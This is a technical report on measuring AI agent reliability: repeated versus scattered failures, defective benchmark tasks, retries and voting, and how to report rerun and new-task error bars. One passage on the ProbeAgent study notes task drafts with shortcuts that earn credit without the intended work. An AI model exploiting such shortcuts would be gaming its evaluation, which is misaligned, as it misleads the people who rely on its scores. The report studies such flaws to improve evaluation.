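A fixed failure may come from a missing tool or piece of knowledge, a misreading the agent repeats, or a defect in the task. Developers can often test for a missing tool or missing knowledge by supplying it and running several new trials. If the agent starts to succeed once it has the relevant manual page, it lacked knowledge. The unworkable slider in *PreAct* was a fault of this type, and retrying would not have fixed it.

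A repeated misreading is harder to notice because the agent's work looks orderly. Mehta (2026), in *Consistency Amplifies*, ran three models five times on each of ten SWE-bench tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the most consistent and the most successful, solving 58% of its trials, compared with 32% for GPT-5 and 4% for Llama-3.1-70B. But 71% of Claude's failures came from tasks on which it made the same wrong assumption in every run.

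Claude failed 21 of its 50 trials, so the 71% represents 15 failures, or three tasks with five trials each (own arithmetic). Three tasks are enough to show that repeated misreading happens, but not how common it is. Asking the same model to review its own work may fail in these cases, since the reviewer could start from the same assumption. Rewriting the instruction, or having a person or a different model state what the task requires before work begins, is more likely to work.

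#### Defective tasks

Benchmark tasks are faulty more often than users might expect. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous specifications. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that follows the airline's policy correctly will fail it every time.

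Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose for all the agents. Their stated confidence also matched their results better, because correct answers they were sure of were no longer marked wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, as one would expect if the faulty tasks produced both kinds of failure. Removing a task with a wrong key removes a perfectly consistent result, while removing an ambiguous task may remove a mixed one.

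Three experts had reviewed each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems before release to screen out such faults. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported a new audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), 35.5% of the audited problems required particular function names that the prompt did not mention, and 18.8% tested for unrelated features.

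The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark (own arithmetic). OpenAI chose the audited problems for their poor results, so the 59.4% can't be used to estimate the fault rate in the rest. Some of the 82 may be scattered failures rather than fixed ones, because an agent that has to guess a function name may guess correctly in some trials. The audit also didn't include problems that o3 solved reliably. Some of those probably have faults too, and without knowing how many, we can't say how much more often the difficult problems are defective.

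Running a reference solution is a quick way to look for defects, but it misses many. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used language models to build new test tasks. Each draft had to pass an automatic check that a reference solution succeeded and that doing nothing failed. This check rejected 349 drafts in 1,451 rounds of building. A separate reviewing agent then read the instructions and the grader's code, and rejected 638 more.

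In 255 rounds, the reviewer found that the grader imposed a requirement that the instructions did not state, and in 92 the instructions could not be followed. Both faults can make an agent fail every time. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work, which would produce undeserved successes. The reviewer was examining unfinished drafts written by machines, so published benchmarks should have fewer faults. But the review shows that a reference solution can miss a hidden requirement. Its writer may know about the requirement, so the solution passes a test that a fair reader of the instructions could not.

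### Repair, hand over or refuse

Once a developer knows the cause, they can add the missing tool or information, reword the instruction, or correct the test. Correcting a test raises the score without improving the agent, so results from before and after the correction aren't comparable.

If repair is impossible or too expensive, the agent can hand the task to a person or refuse it. If a person takes the 40 tasks that Agent F fails, no failures remain. Agent S will still fail about 24 of the remaining 60 tasks, whichever 40 a person takes.

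Doing this requires a way to recognize difficult tasks, and the agent's own confidence is an obvious candidate. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task, then measured calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination means that an agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models.

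An agent's confidence can help decide which tasks to hand over only if it discriminates, meaning that it is higher on tasks the agent will complete than on tasks it will fail. If Agent S reported 60% confidence before every task, matching its overall success rate, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the figure would be useless for sorting tasks. Rabanser and colleagues asked for confidence at the end of each task, so their results provide little evidence about whether agents can recognize a hopeless task at the start. By the end, an agent may have seen its own program crash, which is evidence it lacked earlier, but it may also have already taken an action such as charging a card.

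Handing a customer over to a person can also lead to failure. Huang and colleagues found eight failures in which an agent made the transfer, treated the job as finished and skipped the closing actions the task required.

### Voting and disagreement between trials

When no good checker exists, a developer can run several trials and take the most common answer. If each trial is simply right or wrong, a majority vote of three raises Agent S from 60% to 64.8%, and a vote of eleven raises it to about 75% (own arithmetic). Voting achieves far less than a perfect checker because a single correct attempt can be outvoted. If the chance of success is below one half, voting lowers the score. Voting works better when wrong answers differ from each other, since a correct answer can then win without a majority. It doesn't help Agent F, which repeats the same wrong answers in every trial.

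Disagreement between trials can also be a sign of failure. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several articles. When a model's ten runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of actions, it was right 82–87% of the time. With four or more, accuracy was 41–65%. A failure had a 62–78% chance of showing more disagreement than a success, compared with 50% if disagreement were unrelated to failure.

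*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that success was related to how consistently agents chose and ordered their tools across repeated runs, but had no significant relation to variation in the arguments they gave those tools, such as the text of a search. Conditions with consistent tool choice and order had 90.2% correct results, against 61.2% for inconsistent ones. An evaluator who treats every difference in wording as a warning may therefore send many correct results for review.

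Even the consistent group in Mehta's experiment was wrong 13–18% of the time. No method based on disagreement can detect these errors, so a team that reviews only the tasks on which trials differ will catch scattered failures but miss fixed ones.

### Clearer instructions, feedback and fixed plans

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* compares several remedies on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make the criteria for success explicit, using the grader's code as a guide. In another experiment, they kept the original instructions but allowed up to five retries after a failure. In one version the agent received no targeted feedback, and in the other a simulated user explained how its work differed from what the task required. Each cell of the table gives pass^1 and then pass^3.

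| Model | Original | Clearer instructions | Plain retries | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% / 45.4% | 68.1% / 57.6% | 64.5% / 55.7% | 73.0% / 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% / 61.2% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 73.2% / 66.8% | 77.4% / 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% / 35.7% | 55.5% / 38.2% | 62.3% / 49.6% | 72.7% / 63.4% |

For GPT-5, clarifying the task once helped more than five chances to retry. For Claude the two helped about equally, and for Kimi retries helped more. Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between pass^1 and pass^3 for GPT-5 and Claude but widened it slightly for Kimi, from 15.1 to 17.3 points. Kimi probably began to solve occasionally some tasks it had always failed, which raised its average but made its failures more scattered.

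Plain retries helped GPT-5 less than independent trials should have. A beta distribution fitted to its original figures predicts that six fresh attempts would solve about 75% of tasks at least once, but one attempt plus up to five retries reached only 64.5% (own calculation). The fit seems sound, since it also comes within about a point of the roughly 78% pass@10 and 36% pass^10 that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report. The agent may have repeated its first approach, or had to work among files and windows left by the failed attempt. In either case, a retry helps less than a fresh trial, so the 93.6% calculated for Agent S is an upper limit.

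Clarification and feedback may also help a business less than they helped on the benchmark, because both interventions used the benchmark's grader. A real customer has no grader and may not know exactly what the agent misunderstood.

Removing randomness from the models' output did not reliably help. The team ran three smaller models at temperature 0 with software whose results do not depend on batch size, the combination that made every text identical in the Thinking Machines experiment. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three still solved some tasks in only some of their trials. The same input should now have produced the same output, so the remaining variation presumably came from the desktop, where a window may open slightly later in one trial than in another. Small visual differences can affect results,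 since purely cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

The team also had each of the smaller models write a plan from the instruction and first screenshot, then follow that plan at temperature 0 in every trial. Compared with the original random setting, pass^3 rose for OpenCUA, rose slightly for UI-TARS, and was almost unchanged for Qwen. A plan written before any attempt may be bad, and the agent then follows it in every trial.

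Plans based on earlier attempts helped some models. Starting from the clarified instructions, the team drew lessons from successful and failed runs, wrote them into a plan, and revised it after another round. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 61.8% with the first plan and to 65.1% with the revised one. Kimi's rose from 38.2% to 43.5%, then fell to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2%, then rose to 66.2%. The researchers suspect that Claude, which tended to solve tasks with code, made changes that their feedback tool could not detect. They also used the true results to label the earlier runs, which a developer without a reliable grader couldn't do.

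### Restarting a run that drifts

A monitor could stop a run partway and start again instead of waiting for it to fail. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee estimates what this might achieve on Toolathlon. For each task, he lists the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with the list, divided by the number that appear in either the run or the list. A run that uses exactly the listed tools scores 1, and each omission or extra tool lowers the score.

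Among the 22.5% of model–task pairs with mixed results, successful and failed runs of the same pair had nearly equal adherence for the first half of their length. The difference was 0.012 at the halfway point, 0.015 at three quarters, where it just reached statistical significance, and 0.039 at the end. Lee concludes that failures usually develop gradually. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too than after a call to a listed tool. The increase was larger in failed runs (24.7 points) than in successful ones (20.7), which suggests that successful runs recover more easily.

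Rahman and colleagues also found that a wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong, and that only 30.5% of runs that made a mistake went on to solve the task. Their human annotators usually agreed on where the trouble began, which is in slight tension with Lee's claim that no single early choice decides the outcome. The two measures differ, though. An agent can call all the usual tools and still misread what they return, and Lee's score would not detect that mistake.

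Lee then imagines a monitor that checks adherence when a run is three quarters complete and restarts the third of runs with the lowest adherence. Using recorded runs, he estimates that success among the restarted runs would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%, a gain of 8.8 points. He did not restart any runs, and he leaves that experiment to later work.

The estimate assumes that a restarted run would reach the adherence of successful runs by the same model on the same task. Lee calls this conservative, but it seems generous, because a plain restart is another trial and may drift as well. Trials in the mixed pairs succeeded 49.4% of the time on average. If the restarted runs did no better than that, the gain would be about 4.5 points, half the estimate. This figure is our own calculation and assumes that the flagged runs come evenly from these pairs. To get the rest, the monitor would probably have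 to steer the new run towards the listed tools.

The effect on the whole benchmark would be small. Restarting a third of the runs in 22.5% of the pairs, with a gain of 8.8 points per restarted run, would add about 0.7 points to the average score (own arithmetic). A monitor also can't identify the mixed pairs in advance, so it would restart many runs of tasks the model always fails. And it needs several successful runs of a task before it can list the usual tools, so it only works for recurring tasks. This may not be a problem for a company that runs the same long task every night.

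### Are fixed failures easier to manage?

Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks as "far more manageable" than one with a 60% chance on every task. Lee agrees and adds that people can sort predictable failures in advance, while scattered failures tempt them to retry. Retries take time and computing power, and he sees no principled way to know when to stop.

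A developer can reasonably stop retrying a task when the expected benefit of another attempt is less than its cost. That benefit depends on the chance that the attempt will succeed, which the hierarchical model in the previous section estimates from the failures so far. For GLM-5.1 on AgentLens, the chance is 46% after one failure and 19% after five. For GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld, it is already 6% after one (own arithmetic).

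The greater difficulty is predicting fixed failures on new requests, which developers can do only if the failing requests share a visible feature. Suppose that Agent F would fail 40 of every 100 requests, and that such a feature marks 30 of those 40 and 10 of the 60 it would solve. Sending the 40 marked requests to a person leaves 60, of which the agent solves 50, or 83%. Without such a feature, Agent F has no advantage over Agent S on new requests, since each agent has a 60% chance of solving any one of them.

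Huang and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how often a failure reveals a useful feature. After an agent failed, a language model proposed a cause, and the researchers built "sibling" tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed the subject, data or output format. For example, if the agent had failed to save a report after analyzing a spreadsheet, in a sibling task it might have to query a database and save the result.

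Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 94 had at least three siblings (a number derived from the published counts). The same error occurred in at least two thirds of the siblings for 20 of these 94 explanations, in a smaller share for 26, and in none for 48. So about half of the proposed causes did not predict errors on the new tasks. Some of those explanations may have been wrong. Others may have described scattered failures, because each explanation was based on a single failed run, and the agent might not have failed the original task again. The experiment would be more informative if it started only from tasks that the agent had failed many times.

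Fixed failures also fall on the same people every time. Suppose 100 customers each repeat their own request ten times. With Agent S, nearly everyone has a few failures, about four on average, and most people who try again soon succeed. With Agent F, 60 customers never notice a problem and 40 never get what they need. Rabanser and colleagues give an airline example in which identical customers receive different answers. This is a real objection to scattered failure, but giving everyone the same wrong answer isn't fair either. They also describe an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a bereaved customer he could claim a discount after travelling. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. If the chatbot had made this mistake every time, it would have treated all bereaved customers alike and exposed the airline to many more claims.

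Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections to their approach. One, covered in the first section, is that capable agents will be reliable anyway. They reply in part that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks, so agents will probably remain short of perfect accuracy.

The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. An agent that helps with brainstorming should not produce the same ideas each time, and one that explores different approaches may discover a better one. They reply that developers can weight each part of the reliability score to suit the application, or leave it out. This concedes the objection for creative work but doesn't address consistent failure. Outcome consistency is 1 whether an agent always fails a task or always solves it, so an agent can raise its score by always failing tasks it used to solve occasionally.

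Their recommendation to demand more reliability from agents that work without supervision is more useful here. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can reject a bad one and ask for another, so scattered failures waste only a little time. An agent that issues refunds by itself has no one checking its work. If its fixed failures have a recognizable feature, developers can block those requests before any money moves, but they can't block scattered failures this way. Fixed failures are therefore easier to manage when developers can recognize them in advance and can't undo the consequences, while scattered failures are the lesser problem when errors are easy to detect and retrying takes little time or money.

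### How a useless fix can appear to work

Scattered failures can also make a useless remedy look effective. Suppose a developer runs Agent S once, collects the 40 tasks it failed, adds a line to its instructions that has no effect, and tests those 40 again. Each task still has a 0.6 chance of success, so about 24 will pass, and the developer will seem to have repaired 60% of the failures. If the developer did the same with Agent F, all 40 tasks would fail again.

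This is regression to the mean. The developer selected tasks the agent had failed, and some of those failures were due to bad luck that didn't recur. Rerunning the whole benchmark would have exposed the mistake because, as in the first section, about as many passes would have turned into failures as failures into passes.

The share of failures that a useless fix appears to solve equals 1 minus the repeat-failure rate. Based on the experiments in the third section, that share would be about 6% for Astra on OSWorld, 10% for the pooled Toolathlon models and 47% for GLM-5.1 on AgentLens. A developer working on GLM-5.1 could report that a new prompt had solved nearly half of its failures when the prompt had made no difference.

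To avoid this, the developer should discard the run that selected the tasks and make fresh trials of both the old and the new version of the agent, on the same tasks and during the same period. The old version serves as the comparison group, so if it also solves 24 of the 40 tasks, the fix has done nothing. On OSWorld, the plain retries were the comparison group for retries with the simulated user's feedback. Retries with feedback raised GPT-5's average success by 15.4 points and plain retries raised it by 6.9, so the feedback itself accounts for 8.5 points.

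Tasks that passed the first run should be retested too, because a change can break things that used to work. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues retested every task, counted those that newly succeeded in all three trials, and subtracted those that no longer did. In the first round of plans for Claude, this gave a net loss of 15 tasks. Retesting only the earlier failures would have missed every task that got worse and some that improved.

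One fresh trial of each task per version is seldom enough to show whether a fix worked. With Agent S and 40 tasks, the difference between the two versions' success rates has a standard error of 11 points, so a fix that raised p from 0.6 to 0.7 could easily go unnoticed. Running each task five times with each version reduces the standard error to about 5 points, and a gain of 10 points then starts to be distinguishable from chance. Both standard errors are this report's own calculations.

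## How should variance be reported next to the mean success rate?

A test of a repair, like those in the last section, compares two versions of an agent on one list of tasks. Readers of a benchmark score usually want to know something broader, such as how well the agent fixes software in general. If the agent ran again on the same tasks, its score could change because trials vary. Its score on new tasks of the same kind is more uncertain, because those tasks may also be easier or harder.

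Each kind of uncertainty has its own standard error, which is the standard deviation the score would have across many repeats of the whole measurement. We can call it the rerun error when the repeats use the same tasks, and the new-task error when they use new tasks. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the same distinction in a 2026 guide to evaluation statistics. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the guide, calls accuracy on a benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". NIST tested 22 language models on three sets of questions, and it warns that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

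### Two error bars for one score

Suppose a benchmark has n tasks with T trials each. With W for the within-task variance and B for the between-task variance, the variance of the mean score is

same tasks: W/(nT)

new tasks: (B + W/T)/n

The first formula is the run-to-run variance from earlier, W/n, divided by the number of runs. If the tasks are a sample from a larger population, the variation in p between tasks adds B/n.

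Many papers instead use the binomial formula m(1−m)/(nT), which treats all nT trials as independent draws with the same chance of success. Since m(1−m) equals B + W, the formula equals (B + W)/(nT). For repeated runs on the same tasks, it overstates the variance by B/(nT), because the differences between tasks don't change from run to run. For new tasks, it understates the variance by B(1 − 1/T)/n, because it divides B by the number of trials instead of the number of tasks, and repeating a task doesn't add a new one. With a single trial per task, the formula is correct for new tasks.

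DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym averaged 34.4% over ten runs of 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Dividing 1.5 by the square root of 10 gives a rerun error of about 0.5 points. W, the variance within tasks, is 500 × 0.015², or about 0.113. Subtracting it from the total variance of 0.226 leaves about 0.113 for B, the variance between tasks, and the new-task error is 1.6 points. The 95% intervals are roughly 33.5% to 35.3% for the same tasks and 31.3% to 37.5% for new ones. The table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for different numbers of runs (all own arithmetic).

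| Runs | Same tasks | New tasks | Binomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.65 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.51 | 0.21 |

Going from 10 runs to 100 would cut the rerun error by two thirds but barely change the new-task error. The error from the binomial formula would be small, but that precision would apply only to these particular 500 tasks.

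Nguyen found a similar gap with the small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks four times per session. Within-task variation gave a standard error of 1.01 points, while the binomial formula gave 1.75. For new tasks, the standard error would be about 3.0 points (own arithmetic). Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each, drawing each task's success probability at random between 0 and 1. The binomial formula gave a standard error of 2.5 points. The correct figure for new tasks was 7.3, and within-task variation alone gave 2.0.

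#### Calculating them from a results table

The evaluator can calculate the new-task error without estimating B separately, by taking the standard deviation of the n tasks' success rates and dividing it by the square root of n. This gives the right total because the observed rates already have variance B + W/T. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows, reaches the same result by bootstrapping. A program repeatedly draws tasks at random, with replacement, and keeps all 20 outcomes of each task it draws. The spread of the resulting means gives the interval. The paper correctly adds no within-task term, since that would count the same noise twice.

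To calculate the rerun error for n tasks with T trials each, the evaluator first computes an unbiased estimate of p(1−p) for each task, c(T−c)/(T(T−1)), where c is the task's number of successes. The evaluator then averages these estimates over the tasks, divides by nT, and takes the square root. With three trials per task, substituting the observed success rate c/T for p in p(1−p) would make the variance estimate a third too small on average.

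The new-task error also assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from some population. Milletarì and Kundu call this a modelling assumption that benchmark builders don't guarantee. Deliberately selected tasks may need a different statistical model, and extra trials can't correct an unrepresentative selection.

The interval is too narrow if it treats related tasks as independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while treating each passage as one cluster gave 1.34. Agent benchmarks can also contain related tasks. AgentLens, for example, uses each of its 16 scenarios twice.

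### Comparing two agents

Bjarnason and colleagues give the example of a paper that reports an improvement from 31% to 33% after one run of each agent. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the difference has a standard error of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, so a gain of 2 points is quite likely to be luck.

They calculated how many runs would be enough. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true difference, the number of runs per agent is

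2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a false-positive rate of 5%, and the 0.84 to a power, or chance of detecting a real difference, of 80%. The table gives the KTH results for the smallest, median and largest σ in their experiment.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
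| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Running two agents 36 times each on SWE-bench Verified would take 36,000 trials. The formula assumes σ is known, so evaluators who estimate it from the same runs need about one more run per agent in both the 9-run and 36-run cases (own calculation).

These numbers apply only to the same 500 problems, because σ measures the spread between runs on them. An agent that wins such a comparison is probably better on those problems, but the table doesn't give the number of runs needed to show that it would be better on others.

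#### Paired differences

For new tasks, the evaluator should subtract one agent's success rate from the other's on each task, then divide the standard deviation of the n differences by the square root of n. The variance of the mean difference is

(variance of the true differences in p + W₁/T₁ + W₂/T₂)/n

where the subscripts stand for the two agents. If both find the same tasks hard, much of the between-task variance cancels in the subtraction. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance, since it needs no extra trials. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

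Suppose a second agent had the same variances as DeepSWE-preview and also had ten runs. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference on new tasks would be 2.2 points. If the two agents' values of p had a correlation of 0.8, pairing would reduce it to 1.2 points. Even with pairing, unlimited runs would only reduce it to about 0.95 points, and the smallest difference detectable with 80% power would be about 2.7 points. Nine runs are enough to detect a 2-point difference on the same 500 tasks, but in this example no number of runs on those tasks would reliably detect a 2-point difference on new tasks (own arithmetic).

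Standard errors in the same table can measure different things. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training by reinforcement learning, using 507 Thinkingbox tasks from five business settings. On the 98 retail tasks, the original model scored 64.0% with a standard error of 4.1 points, and the trained model scored 67.9% with a standard error of 4.2 points. The published standard error of the 3.9-point gap was only 0.8 points. The standard errors of the two scores are new-task errors, but that of the gap seems to be a rerun error. If each task was run 20 times, as in the original Thinkingbox study, the formula W/(nT) reproduces the published standard error of the gap in all five settings (own calculation).

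The retail gain is nearly five standard errors, so it is almost certainly real for those 98 tasks. For new retail tasks, the standard error must be above 0.8 because the gain varied between tasks. It would be below the unpaired value of 5.9 if the correlation is positive. The published summary doesn't contain enough information to narrow this range, but anyone with the per-task results could do so quickly.

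Evaluators comparing two agents on the same tasks can also use McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend. It counts the tasks that only one of the agents solved and checks whether the split is more uneven than chance would produce. The test needs one result per task, so adding up repeated trials would count each task several times. To get a single result, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* counts a task as solved only if all three trials succeeded.

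That rule ignores a task that improves from one success to two, so the paper also applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successes on each task. The two tests can disagree. When Kimi received clearer instructions, the number of tasks it solved every time rose by nine, which was not statistically significant, but its average number of successes per task rose by 0.14 out of three, which was statistically significant.

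### More tasks or more trials?

If an evaluator runs b trials in total, so that b = nT, the variance for new tasks becomes B/n + W/b. The second term depends only on the total number of trials. The first shrinks as n grows, so the estimate is most precise when each trial uses a different task. Mustahsan and colleagues consider 400 trials with B five times as large as W. A hundred tasks with four trials each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 trials each. Trying 400 tasks once each would lower it by a further 47% (own arithmetic).

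But with one trial per task, the evaluator can estimate only the sum of B and W, and so can't calculate a rerun error or an ICC, or tell a fixed failure from a scattered one. To separate the two, the evaluator could use the same 400 trials to run 300 tasks once and then repeat a random 100 of them. The standard error would be only 14% higher than from running 400 tasks once each (own arithmetic). The evaluator has to choose the 100 before seeing any results, since repeating only the failures would bias the estimate.

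Most evaluators use an existing benchmark and can't add tasks, so once they have included every task, they can improve precision only by running more trials. Miller suggests stopping when W/T is small compared with B. For DeepSWE-preview, five runs bring the new-task error within 10% of the lowest value it could reach. With very few trials, estimates for individual tasks are rough, and *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proposes fitting mixtures of beta distributions to improve them. A mixture can represent a group of tasks near zero and a separate peak at intermediate success rates, which the single beta distribution used earlier cannot do.

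Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, and gives a true/false test as an example. If the model's values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so every p becomes 0 or 1, W falls to zero and B rises to 1/4. With one trial per question, the total variance is unchanged. With many trials, the variance is higher at temperature 0, because repetition averages out W but can't reduce B.

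Adding tasks also doesn't reduce uncertainty that all the tasks share. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzes 29,923 pass-or-fail results from 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. If two models run in the same scaffold on the same tasks, anything that makes the tasks equally harder for both can't change their order, but a scaffold that suits one model better can. Devstral-2 scored 28 points lower in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent at temperature 0, and running another 500 tasks in R2E-Gym would not have revealed this. An evaluator who wants to compare models, rather than complete agents, should spend part of the budget on a second scaffold.

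### Current practice

Agent benchmarks have often reported results without error bars. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark in which agents compile knowledge about fruit-fly genes, lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld among the influential benchmarks that published success rates without confidence intervals, and attributes the omission to the cost of long trials. Bjarnason and colleagues say that reporting a single run is standard in model releases and on leaderboards, and that authors too rarely state how many runs they did.

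Meta's 2024 technical report for Llama 3 was an early exception among model releases, giving confidence intervals for many question-and-answer tests. Miller found that it used the binomial formula even for tests with partial credit, where the formula tends to give intervals that are too wide. The report also did not account for the fact that some questions shared a passage, which probably made other intervals too narrow.

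Several benchmark papers from 2026 give error bars, but the bars measure different things. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models three times on each task and reported the average score, pass@3 and pass^3. On the 161 tasks in its General group, the median standard deviation between trials was 1.2 points, which the paper describes as much smaller than the gaps between models. That figure measures only the variation from rerunning the same tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 on those tasks was 55.9%, and its standard error from drawing a new set of tasks would be 3.9 points (own arithmetic).

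*RecurSciBench* (2026), which tests whether research agents can improve themselves, also reports errors calculated from reruns. One system, EvoScientist, scored 0.5053 ± 0.0058 before a round of self-improvement and 0.5090 ± 0.0035 after it. The gain is about half its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance, even on the same tasks. *FlyAOC*, by contrast, resamples genes, so its intervals are relevant to new genes, and it warns against reading them as the spread between repeated runs.

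*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) uses both kinds of standard error. Its main scores have "rerun" standard errors for the fixed set of tasks, while its pass rates and costs have standard errors clustered by task. The paper labels each kind and cautions that three attempts per task may be too few for its 95% intervals to be accurate. Without such labels, a reader can't tell whether "±1.5" is a standard deviation between runs, a standard error, or half the width of a 95% interval, or which tasks it applies to.

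#### Four proposals

| Proposal | What to report | What the error bars cover |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Mean and standard error, number of questions and clusters, paired differences with intervals and correlations | New questions |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | Accuracy with a 95% interval, ICC, between-question standard error, and a card describing the setup | New questions in their results, although their formula is binomial |
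| Bjarnason and colleagues | pass@1 from several runs, pass@k and pass^k | Reruns of the same tasks |
| Milletarì and Kundu | Mean, pass@k and pass^k, each with uncertainty, and changes on individual tasks | Either, depending on whether the between-task term is included |

Miller wrote mainly about question-and-answer tests. He warned that pooling repeated answers to the same question violates the assumption of independence, and recommended calculating the standard error from the per-question average scores. Later work on agents builds on this advice but doesn't always follow it.

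Mustahsan and colleagues cite the same warning but recommend the pooled binomial formula for confidence intervals. For GPT-5 on 50 FRAMES questions with 64 trials each, that formula would give 77.3% ± 1.5 points. Their table has about ± 8.5 points, which matches the calculation from question averages (own arithmetic). The table's interval is right for new questions, so anyone copying the method should follow the table rather than the formula. For reruns of the same 50 questions, the interval would be only about ± 1.0 points.

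Their evaluation card lists the benchmark version, model settings, number of trials, method of setting random seeds, scoring rules and known limitations. Its most useful addition is the ICC. If the ICC is calculated correctly, a reader can work out both standard errors from it, the mean and the numbers of tasks and trials, because W is (1 − ICC) × m(1−m) and B is ICC × m(1−m). The card has no field for pass^k or the results of individual tasks.

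Bjarnason and colleagues recommend always reporting pass@k and pass^k beside the mean, to show the best and worst results chance could produce over several attempts. Unlike the ICC, these figures relate directly to how an agent will be used. For example, a developer who plans to allow three attempts can look up pass@3. Bjarnason and colleagues did not report intervals for these figures.

Milletarì and Kundu supply those intervals. For a single task with success probability p and T trials, they derive the variance of the unbiased pass^k estimate as

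sum over r from 1 to k of (k choose r) × (T−k choose k−r) / (T choose k) × (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k))

The estimate averages over all groups of k trials, and the results of groups that share trials are correlated. The fraction in the formula is the chance that two randomly chosen groups share exactly r trials. With five trials and a p of 0.6, the true pass^2 is 0.36 and the standard error of its estimate is 0.27 (own arithmetic), so the estimate for one task is too imprecise to be of much use. Averaging over hundreds of tasks gives a precise figure. Replacing p with 1−p gives the variance for pass@k.

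To get the standard error for reruns of the same benchmark, an evaluator sums these variances over the tasks, divides by n² and takes the square root. For new tasks, the evaluator can just divide the standard deviation of the per-task estimates by the square root of n, as for the mean success rate.

Intervals on pass@k changed the interpretation of the Qwen experiment. The trained model had a clearly higher mean success rate, but the 95% intervals for the difference between the models included zero at pass@5 and pass@20. Pass^k rose more noticeably. Training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes, without enabling it to solve many more. Both versions failed all 20 of their trials on 35 of the 507 tasks (a total derived from the published counts). The mean alone would have shown the improvement but not that it came mostly from a reduction in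 scattered failures.

#### Trials that crash

To interpret any of these figures, readers need to know how trials that ended early were scored. Mustahsan and colleagues counted them as wrong answers, while *RecurSciBench* excludes tasks without a valid run. The choice can change the score considerably. If an agent solves 60 of 90 tasks and crashes in every trial of another ten, it scores 67% when the evaluator drops those ten and 60% when they count as failures. Dropping them also removes ten fixed failures from the results.

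An agent's own crashes and timeouts should normally count as failures, because a user would get no result either. A crash of the testing equipment isn't evidence about the agent, so the evaluator can repeat the trial. In both cases, the report should state how many trials were affected and what the score would be if they were handled the other way.

### An example report

The following report is for an imaginary Agent E, which tried each of 200 tasks five times. It succeeded all five times on 84 tasks, four times on 22, three times on 16, twice on 14, once on 16 and never on 48. All the other results except the entry on crashes and timeouts can be calculated from these counts.

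| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent | Model M 2.1 in scaffold H 4.0, temperature 1.0, at most 200 tool calls |
| Benchmark and grader | Version 3.2, all 200 tasks, graded by automated tests |
| Environment | Fresh container for each trial, 8 GB of memory, 30-minute limit, no internet access |
| Trials | 1,000, in five complete runs on five consecutive days |
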